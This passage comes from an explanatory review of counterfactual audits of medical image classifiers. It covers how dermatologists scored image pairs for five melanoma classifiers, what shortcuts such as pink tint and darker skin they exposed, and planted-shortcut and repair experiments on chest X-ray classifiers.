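The second question was what differed between the two images. Readers could enter any number of attributes under three headings, "lesion", "background" and "other", which reminded them to look beyond the lesion. For each attribute they chose one of five options: present only in A, more in A, more in B, present only in B, or simply different. The last option was for changes with no natural order.

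For the first 100 pairs, each reader described the attributes in their own words. The team then pooled the descriptions and worked with the readers to group them. "Skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", for example, both became an entry for the prominence of skin grooves. For later pairs, the readers could pick an entry from a menu or type a new one if the list lacked what they saw. Afterwards, the readers agreed on how to translate the free text from the first 100 pairs into the same vocabulary.

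DeGrave and colleagues used free text instead of a predefined list to guard against the auditors' own assumptions, since a classifier's criteria need not match the concepts that people use. Dermatologists' checklists for melanoma, such as the ABCD rule, describe the lesion, so a list built from them would have had no entry for hair on the surrounding skin or a pink tint across the whole photograph.

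With free text alone, the work would have been slow and physicians would have given the same change several names. The menu fixes this, but it may also influence what they notice, since someone who has just read "white spots" in the menu is more likely to look for them. Some attributes may therefore have become more frequent after the first 100 pairs for reasons unrelated to the images. Because the team had shuffled the pairs, this bias should have affected all five classifiers about equally, so it should distort comparisons between classifiers less than the frequencies themselves.

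The final lists contain 45 attributes for the dermoscopic images and 67 for the clinical ones. They range from textbook signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil, to "blurriness" and "darker image". DeGrave acknowledges that there is no single correct way to sort free text into categories and that other experts might have made finer or coarser divisions.

Splitting an attribute into several entries divides its records among them and lowers the frequency of each, while merging entries has the opposite effect. The dermoscopic list, for example, has separate background entries for sun damage and for two of its signs, brown spots and telangiectasia (small visible blood vessels), so one reader might record the signs while another records sun damage. The clinical list has separate entries for the number of smaller lesions around the main one, their prominence, and the addition of a pigmented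 one. A broad entry such as darker pigmentation has an advantage in frequency over a narrow one such as white striae (fine white lines) because it covers more kinds of change.

Many entries also call for fine judgements of colour or prominence. McHugh gives the redness around a wound as an example of something raters find hard to grade consistently, unlike whether a patient survived. The paired format probably helps, because a reader only has to decide which of two adjacent images is redder rather than place each on a scale.

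Physicians can also do the much simpler task of grading single images. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, ophthalmologists graded real and generated images as healthy or diseased. This tests whether the generated changes make clinical sense but does not produce a list of them.

### Ninety seconds per pair

With 192 reference images and five classifiers, each dermatologist had 960 pairs to describe. They worked in sets of twenty, which took about half an hour each, or an average of 90 seconds per pair for both questions. All 48 sets took each dermatologist about 24 hours. This total excludes the earlier check for artefacts, which covered at least the 1,920 generated images used in the audit.

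Adding a third reader to the audit would have taken another 24 hours. Adding a sixth classifier would have taken each reader almost five more hours, and it could also have shrunk the sample, because every lesion would have had to pass the screen once more.

The workload also helps explain why readers recorded only the differences they noticed. Asking about every attribute on the list for every pair would have required about 53,000 yes-or-no answers from each reader, or 74 hours at five seconds per answer. Recording only what one notices is far quicker, but a blank can mean either that the attribute did not differ or that the reader overlooked it.

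### From records to a score

Before counting, the team removed the images that either reader had marked as impossible to assess because of artefacts. These made up 4 percent of the total, which suggests that the earlier check had caught most of the unusable images.

The rest of the calculation is a simple average. Let s(e, c, a, d, i) equal 1 if reader e recorded, for classifier c, that attribute a differed in direction d in the pair made from image i, and 0 if not. The score is:

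s̄(c, a, d) = Σᵢ Σₑ s(e, c, a, d, i) / Σᵢ Σₑ 1

The sums run over all images and both readers, so the denominator is the total number of readings, which is 200 for 100 images.

The team translated A and B back into benign and malignant and merged the five directions. "Present only in the malignant version" and "more in the malignant version" both became "malignant", and the team merged the benign labels the same way. Records marked "different" belong to neither group. Merging makes the results easier to read but discards some information about the size of each difference, because a blue-white veil present in only one version counts as much as one that is slightly easier to see in that version.

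An attribute counts as predominant in the malignant versions if its malignant score is more than twice its benign score, and as predominant in the benign versions if the reverse is true. Otherwise, it has no predominant direction. The team chose the factor of 2 to avoid reading too much into small differences.

In an example with invented numbers, two readers look at 100 image pairs from one classifier and record each pair in which the background skin is pinker in one version than in the other.

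| | Pinker in the malignant version | Pinker in the benign version |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 40 | 10 |
| Reader B | 20 | 6 |
| Both readers, out of 200 readings | 60 | 16 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Pinker skin is predominant in the malignant versions because 0.30 is well above twice 0.08. An auditor would conclude that a pink background probably pushes this classifier towards a malignant output. Either reader's records alone would have given the same direction, but reader A recorded the change twice as often as reader B, which the average of 0.30 doesn't show.

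If reader B had instead recorded pinker skin 8 times in the malignant version and 20 times in the benign one, the scores would be 0.24 and 0.15. The attribute would then have no predominant direction, even though each reader alone would have reported a clear one. The same result could arise if both readers agreed perfectly but the classifier responded to pinkness differently in different images. The side-by-side chart of the two readers can be used to distinguish these cases. In the actual audit, the readers usually agreed on the direction.

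Because the team averaged over the two readers, subtle changes that only one of them spotted still count, though an attribute that only one reader ever records can't score above 0.50. If the team had counted a difference only when both readers recorded it, those changes would have been lost, but one reader's idiosyncrasies would have mattered less.

The predominance rule depends only on the ratio of records in the two directions, so a split of three to one passes just as sixty to twenty does, although chance could easily produce the smaller split. When an attribute has no predominant direction, the team's main chart shows the average of its two scores, which understates attributes whose effect depends on the image. For example, if readers record an attribute as greater in the malignant version in 20 percent of readings and as greater in the benign version in another 20 percent, the chart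 shows 20 percent. An attribute that they record in 40 percent of readings, always in the same direction, gets 40 percent, even though readers saw a difference equally often in both cases.

### Choosing which attributes to display

The main chart shows ten attributes from each image collection. To choose them, the team ranked the attributes for each of the five classifiers, with the most frequent first, then added up each attribute's ranks and kept the ten with the lowest sums. In another invented example, an attribute that ranks 3rd, 4th, 2nd, 5th and 3rd has a rank sum of 17 and would probably make the chart. An attribute that ranks first for one classifier but 25th for the other four has a rank sum of 101 and would not.

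Adding ranks instead of frequencies keeps one classifier from dominating the selection just because its image pairs differ in many visible ways. But it favours attributes that the classifiers share and tends to leave out those peculiar to one classifier, which the developer of a single app would care about more.

DeGrave also charts the ten most frequent attributes for each classifier separately, which shows some attributes that the shared chart omits. On dermoscopic images, for instance, blurriness is among the top ten for the phone app SSCD but is missing from the shared chart. Blurriness is hard to interpret, however, because the generator itself may blur one image in a pair more than the other.

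## What the audit of five melanoma classifiers found

The audit dates from 2023 and covers classifiers that researchers and app developers built between about 2017 and 2020. For all five, the darkness of the lesion was the attribute that most often separated the benign and malignant versions of an image. The classifiers differed much more in how they responded to the surrounding skin and to the colour of the photograph.

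### The classifiers and their training images

| Classifier | Origin | Intended images | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Academic research | Clinical and dermoscopic | ISIC, Fitzpatrick17k and others |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic research, later commercial | Clinical | Five collections of clinical photographs |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Clinical | Unpublished |
| SSCD | Phone app | Clinical | Unpublished |
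| SIIM-ISIC | Competition | Dermoscopic | ISIC |

DeepDerm reproduces a 2017 classifier that became well known for performing about as well as dermatologists. It separates malignant lesions from benign ones, while the other four classifiers predict melanoma specifically. This difference matters little when the test images contain only melanomas and their lookalikes, but it may have affected which features DeepDerm learned. DeGrave suspects the makers of the two apps trained their classifiers on public collections such as ISIC.

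The team ran all five classifiers on both dermoscopic images and clinical photographs. ModelDerm and the two apps are not intended for dermoscopic images, and SIIM-ISIC is not intended for clinical photographs, so four of the ten combinations fall outside a classifier's intended use. An odd result in one of these four is weaker evidence of a problem in practice because, for example, few Scanoma users own a dermatoscope.

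### Accuracy on three collections

The team first measured how well each classifier ranked melanomas above their lookalikes in three image collections. Microscopic examination of tissue had confirmed about 65 percent of the ISIC diagnoses, but most ISIC images show light skin. The Fitzpatrick17k photographs cover a wider range of skin tones, but their diagnoses are less reliable. Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) supplied 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, with varied skin tones, some uncommon conditions and tissue-confirmed diagnoses. None of the classifiers could have trained on DDI, because it became public only after the team had obtained the classifiers.

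No classifier did well on DDI. DeGrave charts the AUCs without listing the figures, and marks at least one result in the three collections as worse than guessing. DeepDerm had earlier reached an AUC of 0.88 on its own test images. But DDI is a hard test because doctors usually biopsy only lesions that worry them, which leaves few easy cases. Its skin tones and rare conditions may also have lowered the scores, and an AUC does not measure how much each factor contributed.

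SIIM-ISIC did best on clinical photographs even though it wasn't trained on any. ModelDerm, which was trained only on clinical photographs, did worst on dermoscopic images. DeepDerm and SIIM-ISIC had an unfair advantage on the dermoscopic images because both were trained on images from ISIC.

### Attributes that dermatologists also use

For every classifier and both kinds of image, readers recorded darker lesion pigmentation more often than any other attribute, and in more than half of the pairs. The malignant version was usually the darker one, as a dermatologist would expect, except with ModelDerm on dermoscopic images.

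The number of colours in the lesion also differed between versions for all five classifiers, and the malignant version usually had more. For DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, the malignant dermoscopic versions had more atypical pigment networks, which are irregular meshes of brown lines. A blue-white veil, a hazy bluish patch that dermatologists regard as a fairly specific sign of melanoma, was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC. Structureless areas, uneven pigmentation and regression (pale or greyish areas where part of a lesion has faded) were also usually associated with the malignant versions, though how often varied widely between classifiers.

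The classifiers' rankings differ below darker pigmentation. For each classifier, the table lists the three attributes that readers recorded next most often, taken from DeGrave's separate charts. "Skin" means the skin around the lesion.

| Classifier | Dermoscopic images | Clinical photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Atypical pigment networks; pink skin; visible blood vessels in skin | Darker skin; number of colours; uneven pigmentation |
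| ModelDerm | Redness of lesion; skin grooves; hair | Redness of lesion; redness of skin; pinker or redder skin |
| Scanoma | Atypical pigment networks; number of colours; skin grooves | Number of colours; uneven pigmentation; redness of skin |
| SSCD | Atypical pigment networks; patchiness; number of colours | Darker skin; redness of skin; brown spots |
| SIIM-ISIC | Pink skin; blue-white veil; redness of skin | Darker skin; darker image; browner lesion |

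These ranks are only a rough guide to how much each classifier relies on an attribute, but the differences between classifiers are large. Scanoma's lists are mostly features of the lesion, while most of the attributes in ModelDerm's lists concern redness or the surrounding skin. SIIM-ISIC, the most accurate of the five on clinical photographs, is the only one with the darkness of the whole image near the top of its lists.

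### Attributes of debatable relevance

Some classifiers associated brown spots on the surrounding skin with malignancy, while others associated them with benign lesions. DeGrave cites a later study that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around ordinary moles, so the classifiers that linked spots to malignancy may have learned a real association. The link to benign lesions might also come from the training data, since seborrheic keratoses are harmless and common on older skin.

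Redness of the lesion had an equally inconsistent effect, counting towards malignancy for some classifiers and against it for others. The effect of redness and small visible blood vessels in the surrounding skin could change direction even for a single classifier, depending on whether the image was dermoscopic or clinical. Medical knowledge does not settle which direction is right. Dermatologists have linked a pink rim around a lesion to melanoma, but irritated seborrheic keratoses, which are benign, are also red.

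Hair was usually associated with the benign version in dermoscopic images and sometimes with the malignant version in clinical photographs. Daneshjou suggested to Stanford HAI that a training set might have contained many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin. That could explain the clinical result, but the dermoscopic result would require benign lesions to be the ones more often on hairy skin. DeGrave notes that hair can also indicate where on the body a lesion is.

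For Scanoma and ModelDerm, a net-like texture in the surrounding skin was associated with the benign version. Skin texture, like hair, can reflect body site, and it also varies with age and sun exposure, all of which a dermatologist would want to know. But hair and texture are unreliable substitutes for that information. For example, a patient who had shaved the area might get a different score for the same mole.

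### Attributes that come from the camera

Readers recorded the pink tint, probably caused by lighting or the camera, most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42 percent of the dermoscopic pairs. DeepDerm scored pinker versions as more benign, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant, and the team later confirmed both effects by shifting the colour of real photographs. Darker images and cooler, bluer colours also appeared to influence SIIM-ISIC.

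DeGrave considers these dependencies "almost certainly undesirable" and attributes them to differences in how people took or processed the training images. The disagreement between DeepDerm and Scanoma fits that explanation, because a sign of disease should shift both classifiers' scores in the same direction. A classifier could give the same mole different scores in photos from two phones with different automatic colour correction.

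### Agreement with dermatologists

For each pair, the readers also chose the version that looked more like a melanoma. Their choices generally agreed with the classifier's, most closely for Scanoma on both kinds of image. For ModelDerm, agreement was poor on clinical photographs and negative on dermoscopic images.

Scanoma agreed with the readers more than the other classifiers did on both dermoscopic and clinical images. Higher accuracy does not seem to explain this, because SIIM-ISIC had a higher AUC on the Fitzpatrick17k photographs, which were not used to train it. The quality of the generated images does not seem to explain it either. By kernel inception distance, Scanoma's generator was the most realistic of the five on dermoscopic images but the second least realistic on clinical ones.

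High agreement with dermatologists is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. A classifier with low agreement can still be accurate if it has learned useful cues that dermatologists do not use.

Strong disagreement is more useful because it can signal a problem. ModelDerm, which had a negative kappa, also had the lowest accuracy on dermoscopic images and responded unusually to pigmentation. An auditor could have noticed the disagreement without knowing any diagnoses, because the comparison needs only the readers' choices and the classifier's outputs. Five classifiers and two readers are too few to establish how often such a warning would be right.

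### Three misdiagnosed lesions

DeGrave also uses counterfactual images to examine three lesions that a classifier got wrong.

Scanoma classified the first lesion, which was benign, as malignant. The benign counterfactual had lighter pigment and a less atypical pigment network, so these features probably contributed to the error. The dermatologists on the team found the real lesion worrying for the same reasons and would have taken a biopsy, so measuring the classifier's agreement with dermatologists would not have exposed the error.

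The second lesion was a melanoma that ModelDerm classified as benign. In the version that ModelDerm scored as malignant, the lesion had more colours, as a dermatologist might expect, but it was also paler and redder, and the surrounding skin had less hair. Dermatologists do not normally treat dark pigment as a sign that a lesion is benign, and the redness did not form the pink rim that they sometimes see around melanomas.

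In the third case, Scanoma again misclassified a benign lesion as malignant. The benign version had lighter pigment and a more prominent net-like texture in the surrounding skin. The texture is probably irrelevant to the diagnosis, so this error is harder to excuse than the first.

All three images are dermoscopic, although ModelDerm and Scanoma are meant for clinical photographs. The cases show how such errors can arise, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

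### Darker surrounding skin

In clinical photographs, the second most common difference overall was the pigmentation of the surrounding skin, which was consistently darker in the malignant version. This difference was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images show mainly light skin. The classifiers may be treating dark skin itself as a sign of cancer.

The images do not establish this. In some pairs, the darkening was confined to the edge of the lesion, which made the lesion look larger. In others, it deepened a shadow. It spread evenly across the skin in only some pairs, and even then it could represent either a darker skin tone or dimmer lighting. A generator can change pixel colours without separating the two, and a reader who sees only the result cannot tell them apart. When the team changed the brightness of real photographs, the results depended on the method they used.

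Either explanation could lead to unequal treatment, directly if a classifier responds to skin tone and perhaps indirectly if it responds to lighting. Manufacturers have often designed cameras to expose light skin correctly and paid less attention to dark skin. Flash reflections, which the readers occasionally recorded as a difference, could also affect images of dark skin more.

The dissertation describes this finding more cautiously than the earlier preprint. In the preprint, DeGrave and colleagues wrote that their method "uncovers this bias in an untargeted manner". The dissertation leaves the explanation open and calls for further studies of each dataset, which fits the evidence better.

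If darker skin does raise a classifier's output, the most likely errors are false alarms rather than missed melanomas. An equal rise for every dark-skinned patient would not change the ranking within that group, so it could not explain why a classifier fails to separate melanomas from harmless lesions among those patients.

### Audits since 2025

Later work supports the findings on pigmentation and colour. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained 15 classifiers on ISIC images from 2020 and six on HAM10000, another public collection. They built a generator with a separate control for each of seven dermoscopic features. Turning the pigmentation control from its lowest to its highest setting raised the melanoma output of all 21 classifiers. The average rise for the 15 ISIC classifiers was 3.12 on the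 logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which would take a probability of 10 percent to about 72 percent. Darker images also received higher melanoma scores. Regression had a less consistent effect, with only one of the six HAM10000 classifiers responding to it clearly.

Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, so these classifiers could not learn anything about melanoma. Eleven of them still responded more to pigmentation than to the other features in the comparison, though the average response was about a quarter as strong as that of the real classifiers. DeGrave's team had no such baseline. Darker pigmentation ranked first for all five of their classifiers, but some of that consistency may reflect how readily any image network reacts to a darker lesion. The newer audit also has limitations, because no dermatologist examined its images and its pigmentation control changed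 other features, including the blue-white veil.

Other researchers have studied large multimodal models, which take text and images and answer in text. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined versions of OpenFlamingo, an open general-purpose model from 2023. They searched the model's internal activity for directions that matched words from a list of thousands and affected its answer, then tested the most promising ones by comparing or editing images. Blue and purple dots, which resemble the ink doctors use to mark a lesion for biopsy, made one version more likely to answer "malignant". When the prompt included example cases, this effect disappeared for light skin but remained for dark skin. Audit findings for such a model may therefore hold only for the prompts the auditors tried.

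Another version of OpenFlamingo gave lower probabilities of malignancy for images of faces, necks and scalps than for plain skin. Janizek and colleagues found the scalp effect through a feature that their method labelled "hair" but that responded more to scalps than to hair. This somewhat supports DeGrave's suggestion that hair can be a proxy for body site, although OpenFlamingo is a very different kind of system from the five classifiers.

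Recent evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) compared a network trained on skin cancer images with three newer models trained on broader collections. The cancer network's balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged over the categories, fell from 0.62 on familiar diseases to 0.21 on unfamiliar ones. On DDI, the gap between the best and worst skin tone groups was between 0.10 and 0.18 for the four models. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin, while one of the newer models did worst on the darkest. These results make unfamiliar diseases a plausible reason for poor scores on DDI, but the tasks had different numbers of categories, and each skin tone group had only 55 to 77 test images.

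How patients are grouped also matters. *DermINO* (2025), which presents a general dermatology model, reports stable accuracy across all six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from the lightest skin (I) to the darkest (VI). *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) found that one network's accuracy gap grew from 8.1 to 11.2 percentage points with six skin tone groups instead of three. Some growth is expected, because splitting a group can expose differences that its average hides, and smaller groups vary more by chance.

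Skin tone can also affect what physicians record. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, examined dermatologists' labels for photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, the source of the melanoma audit's clinical images. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that a label mentioned redness were about one sixth as high for dark skin as for light skin. A model trained on these labels reproduced most of the difference. Li and colleagues could not confirm that the dermatologists had missed actual redness, but redness is known to be harder to see on dark skin. Placing two versions of a lesion side by side may make a change easier to spot, but both readers could still miss a faint one. The melanoma audit's findings on redness may therefore apply mainly to lighter skin.

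## Testing a finding by changing the image directly

If a reader notes that the malignant version of a lesion has pinker skin, that is only a hypothesis about the classifier, because the two versions usually differ in other ways too. To test it, an auditor can make a real photograph pinker, change nothing else, and run the classifier again. If the output stays the same, pinkness was probably a passenger attribute in the original pair. If the output moves toward malignant, the classifier responds to pinkness, and the size of the change is the effect size.

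A single photograph may be unusual, so auditors repeat the edit on many and average the results:

average effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [ f(T(xᵢ)) − f(xᵢ) ]

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ is one of n photographs and T is the edit. An average can hide a strong effect. If an edit raises the output by 0.2 for half the photographs and lowers it by 0.2 for the rest, the average is zero, even though the attribute affects every output. Counting how many diagnoses change avoids this problem but misses changes in the output that don't cross the threshold.

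### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

The melanoma team chose colour for this kind of test because standard formulas exist for changing it. Digital images store the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel, and adding red makes a pixel brighter as well as pinker. To change tint without changing lightness, the team converted the images to CIELUV, a colour space that uses one number for lightness and two for tint. One tint number runs roughly from green to red and the other from blue to yellow. CIELUV's designers spaced the numbers so that equal steps look about equally large. The team changed only the two tint numbers and then converted the images back.

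The team shifted the tint of all 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC by 20 units, trying directions all the way round the colour circle. They chose this distance by eye, as a change that was visible but still plausible in a photograph.

On average, DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign and Scanoma rated them as more malignant, as expected from the readers' notes. The largest average change for any classifier and any tint was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, even though readers had recorded pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC. A fall of that size would take a lesion's score from 0.60 to 0.43, below a threshold of 0.50.

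Every shift on the circle is the same size, so the effect of pink can be compared with that of other tints. If a classifier's output fell equally for pink, green and blue, the cause would be unfamiliar colour in general, not pinkness.

The team repeated the experiment with two other ways of shifting colour and reached the same conclusions. The largest average changes were 0.13 and 0.18. All three methods resemble white balancing, the correction a digital camera makes for the colour of the light, so the edits imitate a change that real photographs undergo.

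The readers recorded pinkness as a feature of the background skin, but the colour shift in the experiment also tints the lesion. DeGrave interprets the readers' notes as describing the whole image, since the tint often covered it evenly. The experiment fits that interpretation, but it did not test pinker skin around an unchanged lesion.

### Three ways of changing brightness

Brightness turned out to be harder. The team wanted to know whether the darker skin in many malignant versions reflected a response to lighting, so they brightened and darkened the clinical photographs, where readers had noted such differences most often. They used three methods:

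- multiplying the amount of light in every pixel by a constant, between a quarter and four
- adding or subtracting up to 15 points of CIELUV lightness, which runs from 0 to 100
- multiplying the lightness in Jzazbz, a newer colour space, by a constant between a half and two

The largest average changes in output were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.21. The team set the strength of each method by eye, so these figures are not directly comparable. More seriously, the conclusions about the classifiers varied considerably between methods.

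A likely reason is that the methods treat dark and light areas differently. Suppose a lesion has a CIELUV lightness of 30 and the skin around it has 70, a gap of 40. Adding 15 points to both gives 45 and 85, so the gap stays at 40. Doubling the light gives about 42 and 92, so the gap grows to about 50. A classifier that responds to this gap could score the two brightened images quite differently.

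"Brightness" can therefore mean several different edits. Multiplying the light best imitates a longer exposure, which does roughly the same thing before the camera processes the image. None of the three methods imitates a change in skin tone, which would darken the skin without necessarily darkening the lesion as much. The experiment could not show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone, lighting or both.

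### Why most attributes resist this test

Painting out the brown lines of an atypical pigment network also lightens the lesion, may reduce its number of colours, and leaves a smooth patch that a dermatologist might call a structureless area. These are all separate attributes on the readers' list, so any of them could cause a change in the classifier's output. DeGrave found that neither hand editing nor CycleGANs could reliably change most attributes without changing others.

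The team's direct tests therefore covered only colour and brightness. The colour experiment confirms the finding on pink tint and makes the method as a whole somewhat more credible. But a uniform tint is about the simplest change a generator can make, so success there is weak evidence about pigment networks or hair. DeGrave goes too far in concluding from this experiment that the attributes identified in the audit influence the classifiers in the directions described.

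### Planting a shortcut

When an edit doesn't change a classifier's output, the attribute may be irrelevant or the edit may be poor. The auditor can't easily tell which, because nobody knows in advance what an ordinary classifier relies on. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a classifier on data in which they have planted a shortcut.

The red-dot test of the generator planted a feature that the classifier had never seen, so a good audit should have found nothing. An audit can also be tested on a classifier whose training data contains a shortcut, which a good audit should detect. Training several classifiers with shortcuts of increasing strength, and checking whether the audit's result rises with that strength, is more convincing than testing just one, because a network can ignore an available shortcut if other clues are easier to learn.

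Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, did this for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The shortcut they tested was the direction of the X-ray beam. In a posterior–anterior (PA) view, the beam enters through the patient's back, usually with the patient standing. In an anterior–posterior (AP) view, it enters through the chest, often because the patient is too ill to stand. The COVID-19 team changed side markers by swapping a patch, but the view affects the appearance of the whole radiograph, so an auditor can't change it that way.

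The researchers drew ten training sets from the NIH radiographs, each with 4,945 to 5,904 images. Effusion was present in 9.9 percent of AP images and 17.9 percent of PA images in the least biased set, and in 0.6 and 81.0 percent in the most biased. This bias reverses the pattern they expect in hospitals, where patients with severe effusion are more likely to have an AP image. At each level of bias, they trained a network of the same design using five-fold cross-validation. They split the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four.

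They then redrew every test image in the other view with a generative model, RadCF. It takes a radiograph and the patient's age and sex, the view, and whether effusion is present, and redraws the image with one of these attributes changed. Unlike the generator in the melanoma audit, RadCF receives no information from the classifier, so researchers can use it to test a suspicion about the view but not to find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

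### What the accuracy scores missed

Switching the view changed the classifier's diagnosis in 11 percent of images at the lowest level of bias and 47 percent at the highest. The rate rose almost steadily in between, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between bias and change rate.

As a control, Xing and colleagues mirrored the original images, shifted them slightly or altered their colours, without changing the view. The change rate for these edits stayed flat across the ten levels, so the more biased classifiers were not just more sensitive to image changes in general.

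This control did not involve the generator, RadCF, which may leave traces of its own that a classifier might react to instead of the view. Redrawing each image with its original view would have been a closer control. The ten levels of planted bias partly make up for this, because the researchers used the same generator at every level, and its traces alone can't easily explain why the change rate rose with the bias.

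The same reasoning helps with another weakness, which is that RadCF may sometimes add or remove fluid when it changes the view. In a general evaluation of its view edits, a checking network detected the requested view in 99.6 percent of the images but the original effusion status in only 72.6 percent. Some of these mismatches were probably the checker's own mistakes, since its AUC for effusion was between 0.81 and 0.86. Unintended changes to the fluid could account for part of the 11 percent at the lowest bias, along with the mild association between view and effusion that remained even there, but such changes are a poor explanation for the increase to 47 percent.

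The ten classifiers' AUC on real radiographs stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. Earlier effusion classifiers had scored 0.736 and 0.864 on images from the same NIH collection, so none of the ten would have seemed unusual. On the redrawn images, the AUC of the most biased classifiers fell towards chance.

The AUC on real images is lower than expected if the test images were as biased as the training images. In the most biased training set, 96 percent of the images with effusion were PA and 97 percent of those without it were AP, so a classifier that used only the view would have had an AUC of about 0.96 there. Xing and colleagues describe their test sets as biased too, but judging by the scores, that bias was probably weaker, which would have made the shortcut less useful. The AUC declined gradually as the bias in training increased. A developer who had all ten classifiers might have noticed the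 decline, but one who had only a single classifier would have seen an ordinary score and no indication that the view affected it.

### Repairing the classifier with added images

An edit that exposes a shortcut can also help remove it. Adding a copy of each radiograph to the training data, with the view switched and the effusion label unchanged, stops the view from predicting the label. Xing and colleagues compared this repair with two common ones at three levels of bias. One duplicated the rare combinations of view and diagnosis, and the other made random changes to the training images. All three doubled the size of the training set. The table gives the share of diagnoses that changed when the researchers switched the view.

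| Training data | Lowest bias | Middle bias | Highest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| Random crops, rotations, colour changes and erased patches | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| View-switched copies added | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% |

The untreated figures differ from those in the audit because they come from a separate set of classifiers, and at the highest bias they varied widely between the five rounds of training. Even so, the advantage of the view-switched copies is large. Duplication probably did less because the most biased training set had only 31 AP images with effusion, and repeating them adds no new examples.

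The repair made the classifiers more consistent but hardly better at finding effusion in real radiographs. At the highest bias, the AUC on real images was 0.703 without treatment, 0.712 with view-switched copies and 0.734 with duplication. The AUC gap between AP and PA images was 0.071 after the repair and 0.030 after duplication. A hospital would care about both the AUC and this gap, so a low change rate should not be the only test of a repair.

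### Why the audit needs a different generator

Suppose the generator that makes the extra training images leaves a faint blur on every image it produces. A classifier could learn to ignore the view in blurred images but still use it in real radiographs. An audit with the same generator would test the classifier only on blurred images, so the classifier's predictions would stay steady and the repair would appear to have worked.

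Xing and colleagues explain in an appendix that they used two versions of RadCF for this reason. For the audit version, they adapted both the part that converts radiographs into a compact code and the part that edits the code. For the repair version, they adapted only the editing part. In the main text, however, they say the repair images came from the audit version. Even if the appendix is right, the two versions have the same basic design and were adapted using the same collection of NIH images, so they may share some tendencies. An audit with an unrelated generator, or with real radiographs of the same patients in both views, would be a stricter test.

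In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used a generator that adds a finding, such as a lung mass, to a chest radiograph in response to a written prompt. They trained a classifier on real and edited radiographs, then used the same generator to check whether adding one disease still raised the classifier's output for others. The problem had largely disappeared, but this may have been only because the classifier had been trained on images from that generator. Their tests on real radiographs are better evidence. At outside hospitals, AUC improved by 1 to 11 percent for five of the six findings tested.

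The repair also introduced a new error. Each edited image contained only one added finding, so the classifier learned that one disease made others less likely and tended to underestimate a second disease in patients who had two. A classifier can learn a new shortcut from edited training images if they follow too regular a pattern.

### Isolation, controls and realism

A sound test changes one attribute by a stated amount, compares the result with that of a control edit of equal size elsewhere, and produces a realistic image. Few of the experiments so far meet all three conditions.

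Isolation, meaning that only the intended finding changes, is often the hardest requirement to meet. Cooke and colleagues added single findings to normal radiographs and ran four existing classifiers on them. Every added finding changed the outputs for the other diseases, which they interpret as shortcut learning. But a radiologist and a radiology resident who examined the edited images often saw an unintended enlarged heart. It appeared in 92 percent of the images with added edema (fluid in the lungs) and in 35 to 50 percent of those with other findings. A classifier that raised its output for an enlarged heart in these images may have been right. Auditors can catch such cases by asking readers to list every change they see in an edited image, rather than only check for the intended one.

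For control edits, the COVID-19 study remains a good model. Besides swapping side markers, the team tested whether shoulder position mattered. They copied the shoulder region of a negative radiograph into its top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive images. The probability of COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. They then pasted 1,000 random patches of the same size into the same corners. If r of n control edits have at least as large an effect as the real one, the team's estimate of how often chance would produce such a result is:

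p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

For the shoulders, p was 0.005, which corresponds to four patches out of 1,000. Without the control, the team could not have ruled out that covering the corners with anything would cause the rise. They found the same pattern in a random sample of 20 negative radiographs.

The shoulder edit also shows why auditors should report the size of an effect in more than one way. It multiplied the classifier's predicted odds of COVID-19 by more than 600, but the predicted probability remained very low. An auditor who counted only changed diagnoses would have recorded no effect.

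Researchers disagree about how realistic an edited image has to be. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that clinical plausibility is not essential because an audit concerns the classifier, not the disease. They also object that a generator is a second black box, whose behaviour an auditor can mistake for the classifier's. Their method needs no generator. For a healthy-looking image, it finds a similar one that the classifier calls diseased and identifies a small set of pixels that is enough to produce that diagnosis. It then shifts the values in a patch of the healthy-looking image towards those pixels, step by step, until the classifier changes its diagnosis. An auditor can choose where to put the patch and can trace every altered value to its source.

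This is a fair way to find weaknesses. If a small grey rectangle makes a classifier report a tumour, its developers should know. But hospitals don't produce scans with grey rectangles in them, and a classifier's reaction to one may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary scans. Realism matters more when the claim is about practice, such as whether lighting affects a patient's score. Radiologists can help judge realism, provided they also see real images. In the RoentMod study, the two readers judged 93 percent of 800 edited radiographs realistic, but Cooke and colleagues did not mix in any unedited ones, so the study can't show how many real radiographs the same readers would have rejected.

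## Changing one attribute at a time and consulting a wider panel

An auditor can tint a photograph by hand without changing much else, but few attributes are so easy to isolate. StylEx, which Google researchers introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), automates this. It trains a generator with thousands of internal controls, then changes one control at a time and measures how much the classifier's output shifts. People see only the controls with the largest effects, one by one, and describe what each changes. In the melanoma audit, each pair of images showed every change at once, so the dermatologists had to separate the attributes themselves.

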